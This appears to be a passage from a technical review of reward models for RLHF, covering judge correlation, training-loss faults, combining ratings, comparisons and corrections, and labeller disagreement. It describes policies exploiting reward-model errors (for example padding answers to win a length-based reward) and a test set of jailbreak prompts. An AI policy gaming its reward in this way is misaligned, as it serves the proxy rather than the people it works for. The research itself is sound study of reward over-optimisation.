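Optimisation makes shared mistakes matter more than the average correlation, ρ, would suggest. Researchers usually estimate ρ on ordinary answers, but optimisation favours answers that several judges overrate, even if these are too rare to affect ρ much.

An average over pairs of judges can also hide a cluster of judges who err together. Suppose three judges in a panel of nine always make the same mistakes, and all other pairs are independent. Only 3 of the 36 pairs are correlated, so the mean correlation is 0.083 and the effective number is still 5.4. Yet when those three are wrong, just two more wrong votes would give the wrong answer a majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become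 less reliable. They warn that the effective number describes the loss of independent information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

The formula also assumes that all the judges are equally accurate. Averaging a judge with error variance 1 and an independent judge with error variance 4, with equal weights, gives an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better judge alone. Giving the better judge four times the weight would reduce the variance to 0.8, but developers would need trusted labels to know which judge was better.

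For errors to cancel, the judges must also be trying to estimate the same thing. If one labeller wants short answers and another wants thorough ones, their scores differ because of preference rather than error, and the average may be a compromise that neither likes. Combining scores for different criteria raises a similar problem, since adding an accuracy score to a politeness score determines how much politeness can make up for a lack of accuracy.

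### Coverage

Varied feedback can help even if the judges' errors don't cancel out. An accurate labeller who judges answers in law, medicine and programming gives a reward model examples it would not get if the same labeller judged only answers about cooking. This wider coverage leaves fewer situations in which the reward model has to extrapolate. The benefit requires only that the judges are reasonably reliable in the new situations.

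Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested reward models on data their training did not cover. They trained the reward models on 51,200 preference pairs, with answers from 17 language models and labels from ArmoRM, which again served as the ground truth. The tests used new prompts, answers from four new language models, or both. For most tests they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

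A reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss reached a τ of 0.705 on new prompts answered by the original 17 models. If there are no ties, this means it ordered about 85% of pairs correctly, about as well as on its training prompts. When new models answered the new prompts, τ fell to 0.587, or about 79% of pairs. It was 0.592 when the new models answered familiar prompts, so almost all of the drop came from the change in which models wrote the answers. However, the new prompts came from the same dataset as the old ones, and a real change of subject might have lowered τ more.

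Hong and colleagues conclude that using diverse models to write the training answers is crucial. This is plausible, but they didn't compare 17 models with, say, five, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variety helped. Answers from 17 models were still not enough to prepare the reward model for answers from four others. This matters because a policy in training is also a new source of answers, and it keeps changing.

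### Evidence that separates rival rewards

Feedback can also be accurate and plentiful but fail to determine what the reward model should reward. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so the labels can help determine a feature's weight only if the compared answers differ in that feature.

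Suppose the reward is a times accuracy plus b times length, and in every training pair the better answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The score gap is always a + b, so the labels can determine a + b but not a or b separately. A reward based only on accuracy (a = 2, b = 0) and one based only on length (a = 0, b = 2) both give a gap of 2, and both predict that labellers will choose the better answer 88% of the time. A million more labels on similar pairs would not distinguish the two rewards, however varied the labellers were. A policy trained on the length reward would learn to pad its answers.

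A few pairs in which the more accurate answer is one unit shorter would distinguish between the two rewards. The gap for these pairs is a − b, so labellers would choose the accurate answer 88% of the time under the first reward and 12% under the second. This evidence would rule out a rival explanation of the earlier labels without relying on errors to cancel, so one competent labeller could supply it.

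Other forms of feedback may rule out candidate reward functions that comparisons can't. Ratings on a common scale, for example, could show whether a cooking answer is better than a legal one. The reward-rational choice framework develops this idea by treating each form of feedback as a choice that carries evidence about the reward. The benefit depends on developers correctly modelling how people produce the feedback. If they read a rating of 3 as "mediocre" when the rater meant "fine", they may rule out the right reward and keep the wrong one.

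### Errors that come from the training objective

All these arguments depend on brittleness being a problem with the feedback, but Hong and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the Bradley–Terry loss itself. A reward model scores an answer by multiplying a vector h, its internal representation of the prompt and answer, by a weight vector w. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens, even when the model already ranks them correctly. Since the length of w stayed near 1 in their experiments, training widened the gaps largely by pushing the representations further apart. The lengths of h, known as hidden-state norms, became more spread out and varied differently on unfamiliar answers. Hong and colleagues call this excessive spread the main source of over-optimisation.

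Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch of B pairs:

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)^2$$

The penalty is zero for a batch with scores of 10 and −10, even though they describe it as holding down extreme scores. Over many random batches, the formula discourages a pair's average score from differing between prompts. The preference labels don't determine these differences. The norms did become less spread out, but the reason is less clear. Dividing the scores by their own size, a more direct way to remove the influence of the norms, made the reward models worse in every test.

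BSR improved robustness. In the Qwen experiment, it raised τ from 0.705 to 0.720 on new prompts and from 0.587 to 0.611 when the answer models were also new. These gains are modest next to the drop of about 0.11 that the new models still caused. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model stopped improving on ArmoRM's score in the second half of training, while one trained with the BSR model kept improving. In an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the strongest penalty reduced reliance on style but didn't improve overall accuracy. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score hardly changed (70.1% before and 70.0% after).

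In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried BSR on a smaller Gemma model and found that it didn't improve average accuracy on RewardBench (72.23% with BSR, 72.25% without). RewardBench doesn't test robustness under optimisation, so the result limits Hong and colleagues' claim more than it contradicts it.

Xie and colleagues identify a different fault in the same loss. The size of the update to the weights w from one pair is

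$$\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, but the second measures how different it finds the two answers. If two pairs are equally misranked and one has representations ten times closer together, it produces an update a tenth of the size. A correct proof and a copy with one false step are likely to be such a pair. Xie and colleagues rescaled the updates to offset this distance, and the Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7% with the same training data.

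More varied data could answer part of this objection. When all the judges agree on a pair, widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss, but when they split two to one, widening it beyond 0.69 raises the loss. Disagreement therefore limits how far training pushes the scores apart. This may not make a reward model more robust. In Xie and colleagues' tests, label smoothing, which treats every pair as slightly contested, lowered the Gemma model's average RewardBench accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0%, although real disagreement would occur mostly on pairs where the better response is unclear.

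Where judges agree, adding more of them does not remove the pressure on the reward model to widen the gaps between its scores. And if developers add pairs of near-identical answers to teach fine distinctions, a model trained with the ordinary loss will learn least from the pairs they most need it to learn from. Some of the benefit of varied data may appear only after developers change the loss.

A better loss doesn't remove the need for coverage either. Wu and colleagues suspect their paraphrase penalty didn't help on altered safety items because the training data, a set of open-ended conversations, had no explicit safety examples.

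## Different forms of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions

A comparison shows only which of two answers a labeller preferred. The same labeller could rate an answer, write a better one, correct the faulty part or describe what good answers have in common, and each would give somewhat different evidence about the reward. To use them together, developers have to decide what a rewritten answer implies about the reward and how much weight to give it relative to, say, a rating of 3.

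Most research on this question comes from robotics and other control tasks, where the reward model scores a trajectory, the sequence of a robot's states and actions. The theory also applies to a chatbot's answers, but most of the experiments are on much simpler problems.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every form of feedback as a choice. The person picks one option from a choice set, C, which contains everything they could have done. Because only trajectories have rewards, a grounding function, ψ, converts each option into a trajectory. People pick better options more often, and the probability of picking option c* is

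$$P(c^*\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The rationality coefficient β (unrelated to earlier uses of the letter) describes how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they become almost certain to pick the best option.

In a comparison, the choice set contains the two trajectories shown, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and the grounding function maps each one to itself. The formula then reduces to σ(β[r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)]), which is the Bradley–Terry model when β is 1.

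A correction is harder to model. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, and the laptop's owner pushes the arm 10 cm further away. The choice set contains every push she could have made, including no push at all. Her push moves only one point on the path, so the grounding function maps it to a whole path that bends smoothly through the new point and keeps the original start and end.

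Suppose she had only three options, leaving the arm alone, pushing it 10 cm or pushing it 20 cm, and that there are three candidate rewards. The first favours a moderate distance from the laptop and scores the three resulting paths 0, 2 and 1. The second favours the shortest path and scores them 0, −1 and −2. The third favours the maximum distance and scores them 0, 2 and 4. With β at 1, the moderate-distance reward gives the 10 cm push a probability of e²/(e⁰ + e² + e¹), or 67%. The shortest-path reward gives it 24%, and the maximum-distance reward only 12%, because someone with that reward would probably have pushed further.

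Developers would lose some of this evidence if they recorded the push as a comparison between the old path and the new one. The moderate-distance and as-far-as-possible rewards both score the new path at 2 and the old one at 0, so both give an 88% probability that the new path is preferred.

### Two forms in one likelihood

If separate pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, the probability of all n of them is the product of their individual probabilities:

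$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

Each form keeps its own choice set, grounding function and β, but a single reward has to explain everything.

Suppose the owner also compares the original path with the one 20 cm away and prefers the second. The three candidate rewards start out equally likely, and the table shows the probability of each after the push alone, after the comparison alone and after both.

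| Candidate reward | Scores (original, 10 cm, 20 cm) | After push | After comparison | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate distance | 0, 2, 1 | 65% | 40% | 77% |
| Shortest path | 0, −1, −2 | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| As far as possible | 0, 2, 4 | 11% | 54% | 18% |

The comparison nearly rules out the shortest path but can't show that 20 cm is too far. The push supplies that evidence.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. If the owner wrongly thinks the cup is about to overflow, that belief affects both her push and her comparison, and the formula counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Jeon and colleagues also note that a person's choice of which form of feedback to give can be informative. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests no small correction would have been enough.

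### Assuming the wrong reliability

With comparisons alone, β hardly affects the ranking. Doubling β and halving every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so training can compensate for a wrong β by changing the scale of the scores. With two forms of feedback, the ratio between their β values determines which one prevails when they conflict.

Many earlier methods left β at 1, or used some other fixed value for every form of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show why setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. If a person makes a choice c that is worse than the best option c*, then under the true reward r* and an assumed coefficient of β̂,

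$$P(c\mid r^*,\hat\beta)\le \exp\big(-\hat\beta\,[r^*(c^*)-r^*(c)]\big)$$

The probability of the mistake under the true reward therefore shrinks exponentially as β̂ rises, so the learner favors some other reward that makes the mistake look sensible. Suppose one candidate reward scores the first of two paths one point higher, and another scores the second path one point higher. Each choice between the paths shifts the odds between the two rewards by a factor of e^β̂. If developers set β̂ to 10 for corrections and 1 for comparisons, one mistaken correction cancels ten correct comparisons.

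Setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. If a person never errs, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other reward does, whatever β the developers assume. A β that is too low only makes the learner less certain than it could be.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated navigation tasks on coloured grids, with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They estimated β by asking the simulated person for feedback on four known rewards, five times each. When the simulated people were very erratic, learning with the estimated β worked much better than with the default of 1, and about as well as with the true value.

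They then simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but it didn't help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Lowering β reduces the weight given to a whole form of feedback, which only roughly corrects for errors that all point the same way.

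Reliability also affects which form of feedback is most worth collecting. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first, when little is known about the reward, and that comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons could be more informative from the start if people were unreliable, even when β was equal for both forms. An erratic demonstrator chooses from a huge set of paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, while the designer of a comparison can limit the choice to two informative paths.

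Assuming a low β is therefore less safe when an algorithm chooses what to ask. In a simulation where comparisons had a β of 10 and demonstrations had a β of 0.1, assuming a β of 1 for both undervalued the comparisons and led to a choice of questions that noticeably hurt learning.

### Assuming the wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes how a robot can misread a person's preferences when it is wrong about which options she had. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error isn't due to carelessness, because she made the best choice available to her.

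They tested these mismatches on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her choice set, and the robot inferred a reward from it while assuming a different set. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on this inference instead of one made with the correct set. Median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so the mismatch often did no harm.

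In the worst type, the robot's set included a better path that the person couldn't choose, and the person's set included paths missing from the robot's. Mean regret was 2.059, with a maximum of 24.7. The mean was only 0.228 when the robot's set also contained all the person's options, and −0.001 when the person had access to the best path.

The large losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set. For example, she might have two long paths through lava and pick the one with slightly less. If the robot's set contains her chosen path and several shorter, safer ones, the robot infers that she wants a long walk through lava, when she wants the opposite.

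Some mismatches cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping her set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero over random pairs of sets in which both orders are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, since this makes the worst type of mismatch less likely. But this isn't always safe. The robot in the peanut example assumed too large a set, as did the robot in a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal and the regret was 0.666.

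They tested only demonstrations, but the problem plausibly extends to written feedback. If a labeller rewrites a medical answer without knowing about a new treatment, an algorithm built on the assumption that she considered every possible answer will wrongly count her rewrite as evidence against that treatment. Comparisons are less prone to this error because the labeller sees both answers, which is a good reason for their popularity in addition to how easy they are to give.

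### Six simulated forms in control tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison of six forms of feedback in ten control environments. Six of the environments involve making simulated bodies run, walk, hop or swim, one involves a robot arm, and three involve driving. The team generated 10,000 pieces of each form of feedback and repeated this five times to allow for chance differences between datasets.

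No people took part. The team trained expert policies on each environment's true reward and cut trajectories from various stages of that training into segments of up to 50 steps. A program then produced the feedback:

| Form | What the program provides | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's true return | To predict the score |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher true return | To score it above the other segment |
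| Demonstration | A segment from an expert policy | To score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's continuation from the segment's own starting state | To score it above the original segment |
| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | To predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters | To score it above the other cluster |

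Here "return" means total reward over a segment, with later steps counting for less. The four relative forms use the Bradley–Terry loss. Ratings and descriptions use squared error, which for n segments ξ with ratings v(ξ) is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\xi}\Big(v(\xi)-\sum_{s\in\xi}\hat r(s)\Big)^2$$

where r̂(s) is the predicted reward at each step. The team trained a separate reward model on each form and then trained new policies against it, measuring success by the true reward.

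Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences were generally best, though demonstrations were best in the swimming task. In three environments, some forms produced policies as good as the experts, but in others, such as the swimming task and a four-legged walker called Ant, every form did much worse than training on the true reward.

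The success of descriptions should be treated with some caution. Equal numbers of labels didn't mean equal amounts of information, because each description gives the reward for what is effectively a single step, while a rating gives one number for up to 50 steps and the reward model has to infer which of them earned it. It is also hard to imagine a person stating the average reward of a cluster of joint angles and motor forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be difficult to collect.

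To simulate mistakes, the team added random noise to the underlying rewards, drawn from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of the reward range. This shifted ratings and descriptions up or down and reversed some comparisons, mostly those between segments with similar returns. For demonstrations, they added noise directly to the recorded states and actions. One setting controlled the amount of noise for all six forms.

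Reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust to noise, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it worked like label smoothing, by reducing the influence of nearly equal pairs on the reward model.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward also poorly predicted how well its policy would perform. In Ant, reward models correlated well with the true reward but trained mediocre policies. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, policies came close to expert performance even though the correlations were lower, particularly with demonstrations. Perhaps a reward model that can distinguish expert behaviour from random movement can lead a policy towards the expert's behaviour without ranking mediocre attempts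 correctly. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and training results in language models.

### Combining the six forms

The team combined the six reward models by averaging their scores, and also tried giving more weight to models that were more certain of their predictions. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the combination matched the best single form of feedback and clearly beat the average one. In Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it performed at or below the average of the single forms, so picking one form at random would have worked about as well with a sixth of the feedback.

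An earlier, simpler experiment in HalfCheetah suggests a possible reason. Every combination of two forms that left out corrections beat both of its components, while combinations that included corrections, the weakest form, did worse. One would expect this from averaging judges of unequal quality without weighting them properly. The evidence comes from four training runs in one environment, so it doesn't establish that corrections are a poor form of feedback in general.

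Averaging rewards also differs from multiplying likelihoods. In the coffee example, fitting a reward model to the comparison alone would select the as-far-as-possible reward, and fitting one to the push alone would select the moderate-distance reward. Averaging the two gives the 10 cm path a score of 2 and the 20 cm path a score of 2.5, so the policy would go too far. With a single reward fitted to both the comparison and the push, the policy would take the right path. The disappointing Walker2d result is therefore stronger evidence against averaging than against combining forms of feedback in general.

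The main limit of Metz and colleagues' study is that all the feedback came from one true reward, either directly or through experts trained on it. The noise was random and similar for every form of feedback. With real labellers, each form is likely to have its own biases. A labeller may be lenient when rating but strict when correcting, or may prefer a kind of answer she can't write herself. Errors can cancel only if they differ in ways like these, and the simulation barely included such differences. The results show that a reward model can learn from several forms when the feedback is nearly right.

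### Ratings against comparisons

In theory, ratings can provide more information than comparisons. A comparison carries at most one bit, while a rating out of ten can carry up to 3.3 bits. Ratings can also show how much better one answer is than another, and they allow answers to different prompts to be scored on the same scale.

These advantages depend on raters using the scale in the same way. If one rater scores everything two points lower than another, squared-error training treats the gap as a disagreement about quality, even though both would give the same answers in every comparison. This problem did not arise for Metz and colleagues, whose program used the same ten bands for every segment within a dataset.

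A person's rating scale can also shift. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore model a punishment as a comparison in which the person prefers the trajectory they expected to the one the robot produced, but the learner can't observe the expected trajectory. If expectations rise as a policy improves, ratings can stay flat while quality goes up. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward may have had the same weakness.

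*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to rate robot videos, and answers to questions about them, from 1 to 5, and also to compare them in pairs. The ratings and the comparison gave opposite orders for 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label. If there is a single correct order, at least one of the two judgements is wrong in every such case. A single judge can therefore make different mistakes when the form of the question changes, which is some evidence that a second form adds information.

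It also creates a practical problem, since a reward model can't satisfy both labels. Wang and colleagues found that comparisons agreed better with human experts than ratings did, so they kept the comparisons and changed the ratings as little as possible to fit. Suppose the comparisons put four videos in order from worst to best, and their ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The two middle ratings conflict with the comparisons, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. This gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

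A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected labels scored 77.96% on a benchmark of ratings and comparisons, close to the 78.09% scored by GPT-5-mini, the AI judge used to train it. An earlier open model trained only on ratings scored about ten points lower. The new model was also trained on comparisons and questions about the videos, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

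The correction removes every reversal from the training labels by assuming that the comparison is right. When the comparison is wrong, the method can replace a good rating with a bad one, and it also removes the disagreement that might have helped developers notice the error.

### Feedback from real people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards. The team deliberately made the demonstration controls hard to use, so that even someone who knew the right path would struggle to follow it. For each reward, the team estimated each person's β from their feedback on the other four.

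Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference with comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose which form of feedback to request. This is direct, if limited, evidence that treating two forms as equally reliable can lose the benefit of using both. But the experimenters told participants which reward to pursue, so the study tested whether an algorithm could recover a known goal from imperfect feedback. People judging a chatbot's answers have their own goals, so developers can't calibrate β by assigning them one.

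Real preferences can be harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods of learning rewards from comparisons in control tasks, mostly using simulated labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model. When they used comparisons from crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted held-out choices well.

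Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in the workers' preferences, though careless labelling could produce a similar result. They collected only comparisons, so we can't tell from the experiment whether ratings or corrections would have helped. If their explanation is right, collecting more forms of feedback from the same pool of workers would not solve the problem by itself, because multiplying the likelihoods assumes that all the feedback reflects a single reward.

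## Feedback from people who disagree

Fitting one reward to everyone's feedback works best when everyone judges by the same standard, but people who label chatbot answers often don't. Collecting more labels can correct for mistakes, but it won't resolve disagreements between careful labellers who read the question differently or want different things from an answer.

Recruiting a wider range of labellers might help a reward model represent more of the people who will use the policy, and it might make the reward model harder to exploit, but it could do one without the other. A reward model that perfectly predicted what wealthy American students want would give a policy no errors to exploit, yet it would represent hardly anyone else. Even labellers who were representative of the world's population could all overrate long, confident answers, and a policy could exploit a reward model that learned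 this bias.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and different wants

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation. Lapses of attention are mostly random. Systematic variation includes an annotator's preference for short answers, and disagreement over an ambiguous question when certain kinds of people tend to read it one way.

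Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often labellers disagree and why. They used two collections of preference pairs with prompts mostly from real users: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair. These were among the most common:

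| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer it introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Most of the other disagreements concern taste more than deep values, such as whether the answer to a question about necklaces should be 53 words or 356. The "errors" row covers more than careless labelling, since annotators may notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. Coding the causes also takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately on them (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

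Mistakes are much more common among labels that other judges reject. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with the preferences of eight leading reward models. All eight models preferred the other answer for 7% of the labels. Three new annotators then examined a sample. Where most of them also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favoured the answer that suggested asking the dog.

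If the 64% holds for the whole dataset, mistakes of this kind make up at most 4.6% of its labels, though there must be other mistakes among the labels that some of the reward models accepted. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the team attributed only 2% of cases to mislabelling, 28% to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. The labelling form can also create disagreement. The original form required a choice between the two answers, whereas the new annotators could mark both as bad and did so for many of the harmlessness pairs.

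Estimates of how common disagreement is also depend on how fine the rating scale is. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States and Germany to rate answers on five-point scales. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases, but many of these differences may be only one point.

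When people also find several answers acceptable, picking one winner can make them appear more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support. The team interprets this as evidence of several valid cultural or historical viewpoints. For example, Malaysians may date independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

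Some of the written justifications fit that reading, but the 79% figure gives it little support. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study is about representation and what a single winner leaves out. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they did not measure exploitability.

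### What one reward model learns from a divided group

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is and which instructions they were following. They prove how hidden context affects what the Bradley–Terry model learns when labels are unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

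Write p(a, c) for the share of labels that prefer answer a to answer c. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the likelihood is highest when, for every answer a,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the sum of the model's predicted win rates for a against each of the other answers, and the right side is the same sum in the data. Because σ is increasing, an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total. The two totals must match, so the scores rank the answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can rank one answer above another that most people prefer to it.

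Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the resulting comparisons and the scores that fit them, with B's score set to 0.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.55 |

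Although 60% of labellers prefer A to B, the fitted model gives B the highest score and predicts that 58% prefer B to A. A policy trained on these scores will learn to write B.

This outcome may be acceptable, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people like A least. The bigger concern for developers is that the winner depends on C, an answer that everybody considers worse than B. A would win if C were removed, or if the A–B pair appeared more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs. Developers usually choose which pairs to collect based on cost or convenience, and that choice can decide which group's preferred answer wins, even if the labellers stay the same.

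Labellers can also manipulate the result. If everyone who favours A falsely ranked B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win. A little over a third of them would be enough to make A win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport preferences, which is familiar from research on voting. People can therefore exploit a reward model through its training labels as well as through the policy.

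Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too rich to qualify for the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant annoys 80% of users, who each lose 1 point, and helps the other 20%, who each gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of users would choose an answer that leaves the grant out, so the reward model learns to score such answers higher. Reward models trained on ratings with squared error would learn the average instead, if raters used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of these averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

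Random mistakes are less harmful than systematic differences between people, which can change the ranking of answers. If the mistakes follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. With enough labels, such mistakes therefore leave the ranking mostly intact.

If a reward model gave two answers similar scores where people are divided, developers would know not to push the policy hard towards one side. Standard reward models narrow the gap only slightly in these cases. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority scores from HelpSteer2 and tested it on new pairs. The average gap between the two answers was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the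 gap was 0.86. Training on every individual label shrank the gaps, but they were still similar for divided and undivided pairs. The study tests whether a reward model recognises disagreement, which matters for representation, but not what happens when a policy exploits the scores.

### Scores that include a spread

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call the mean-and-variance model, each answer has a normal distribution of scores with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a labeller prefers a to b is

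$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If labels on an answer conflict in ways that its mean can't explain, training increases s. A second version, the categorical model, divides the range of scores into fixed levels and predicts a probability for each. In both cases the spread is supposed to describe real variation between judgements, so it should remain however many labels developers collect.

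They tested this on Anthropic-HH, where some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction behind each label. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt was paired with one safe answer and one harmful answer.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
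|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted score distribution. A harmful but very helpful answer gets a high mean score and a wide spread, so its worst plausible score is low. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, and the categorical model did worse than a single-score model when ranking by mean score.

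This is limited evidence about robustness, because the answers were fixed in advance and nobody trained a policy to find new ones that the cautious score overrates. The hidden context was the labelling instruction, so the experiment also doesn't show what would happen with a wider range of people.

The cautious rule could also make representation worse. In the college example, 80% of users lose a point when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, so the bottom 1% of the distribution is a loss, and the rule rejects the information despite its positive average. It penalises any answer people disagree about, whether the objectors have spotted a danger or are mildly bored. To avoid harmful answers without losing those that matter to a minority, developers would need to know why people disagree, which they can't tell from the spread.

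Zhang and colleagues also used labels from different annotators to train reward models that predict a spread of scores. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Their AUROC was 0.16 higher, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't distinguish an answer that half of people love and half hate from one with a wide spread of middling opinions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diffusion Reward Models* by borrowing a technique from image generation. Their model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score for the answer. Repeating this many times produces a sample of scores, which can have any number of peaks. They report that the samples had more peaks as human disagreement grew, and that policies trained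 with the model improved.

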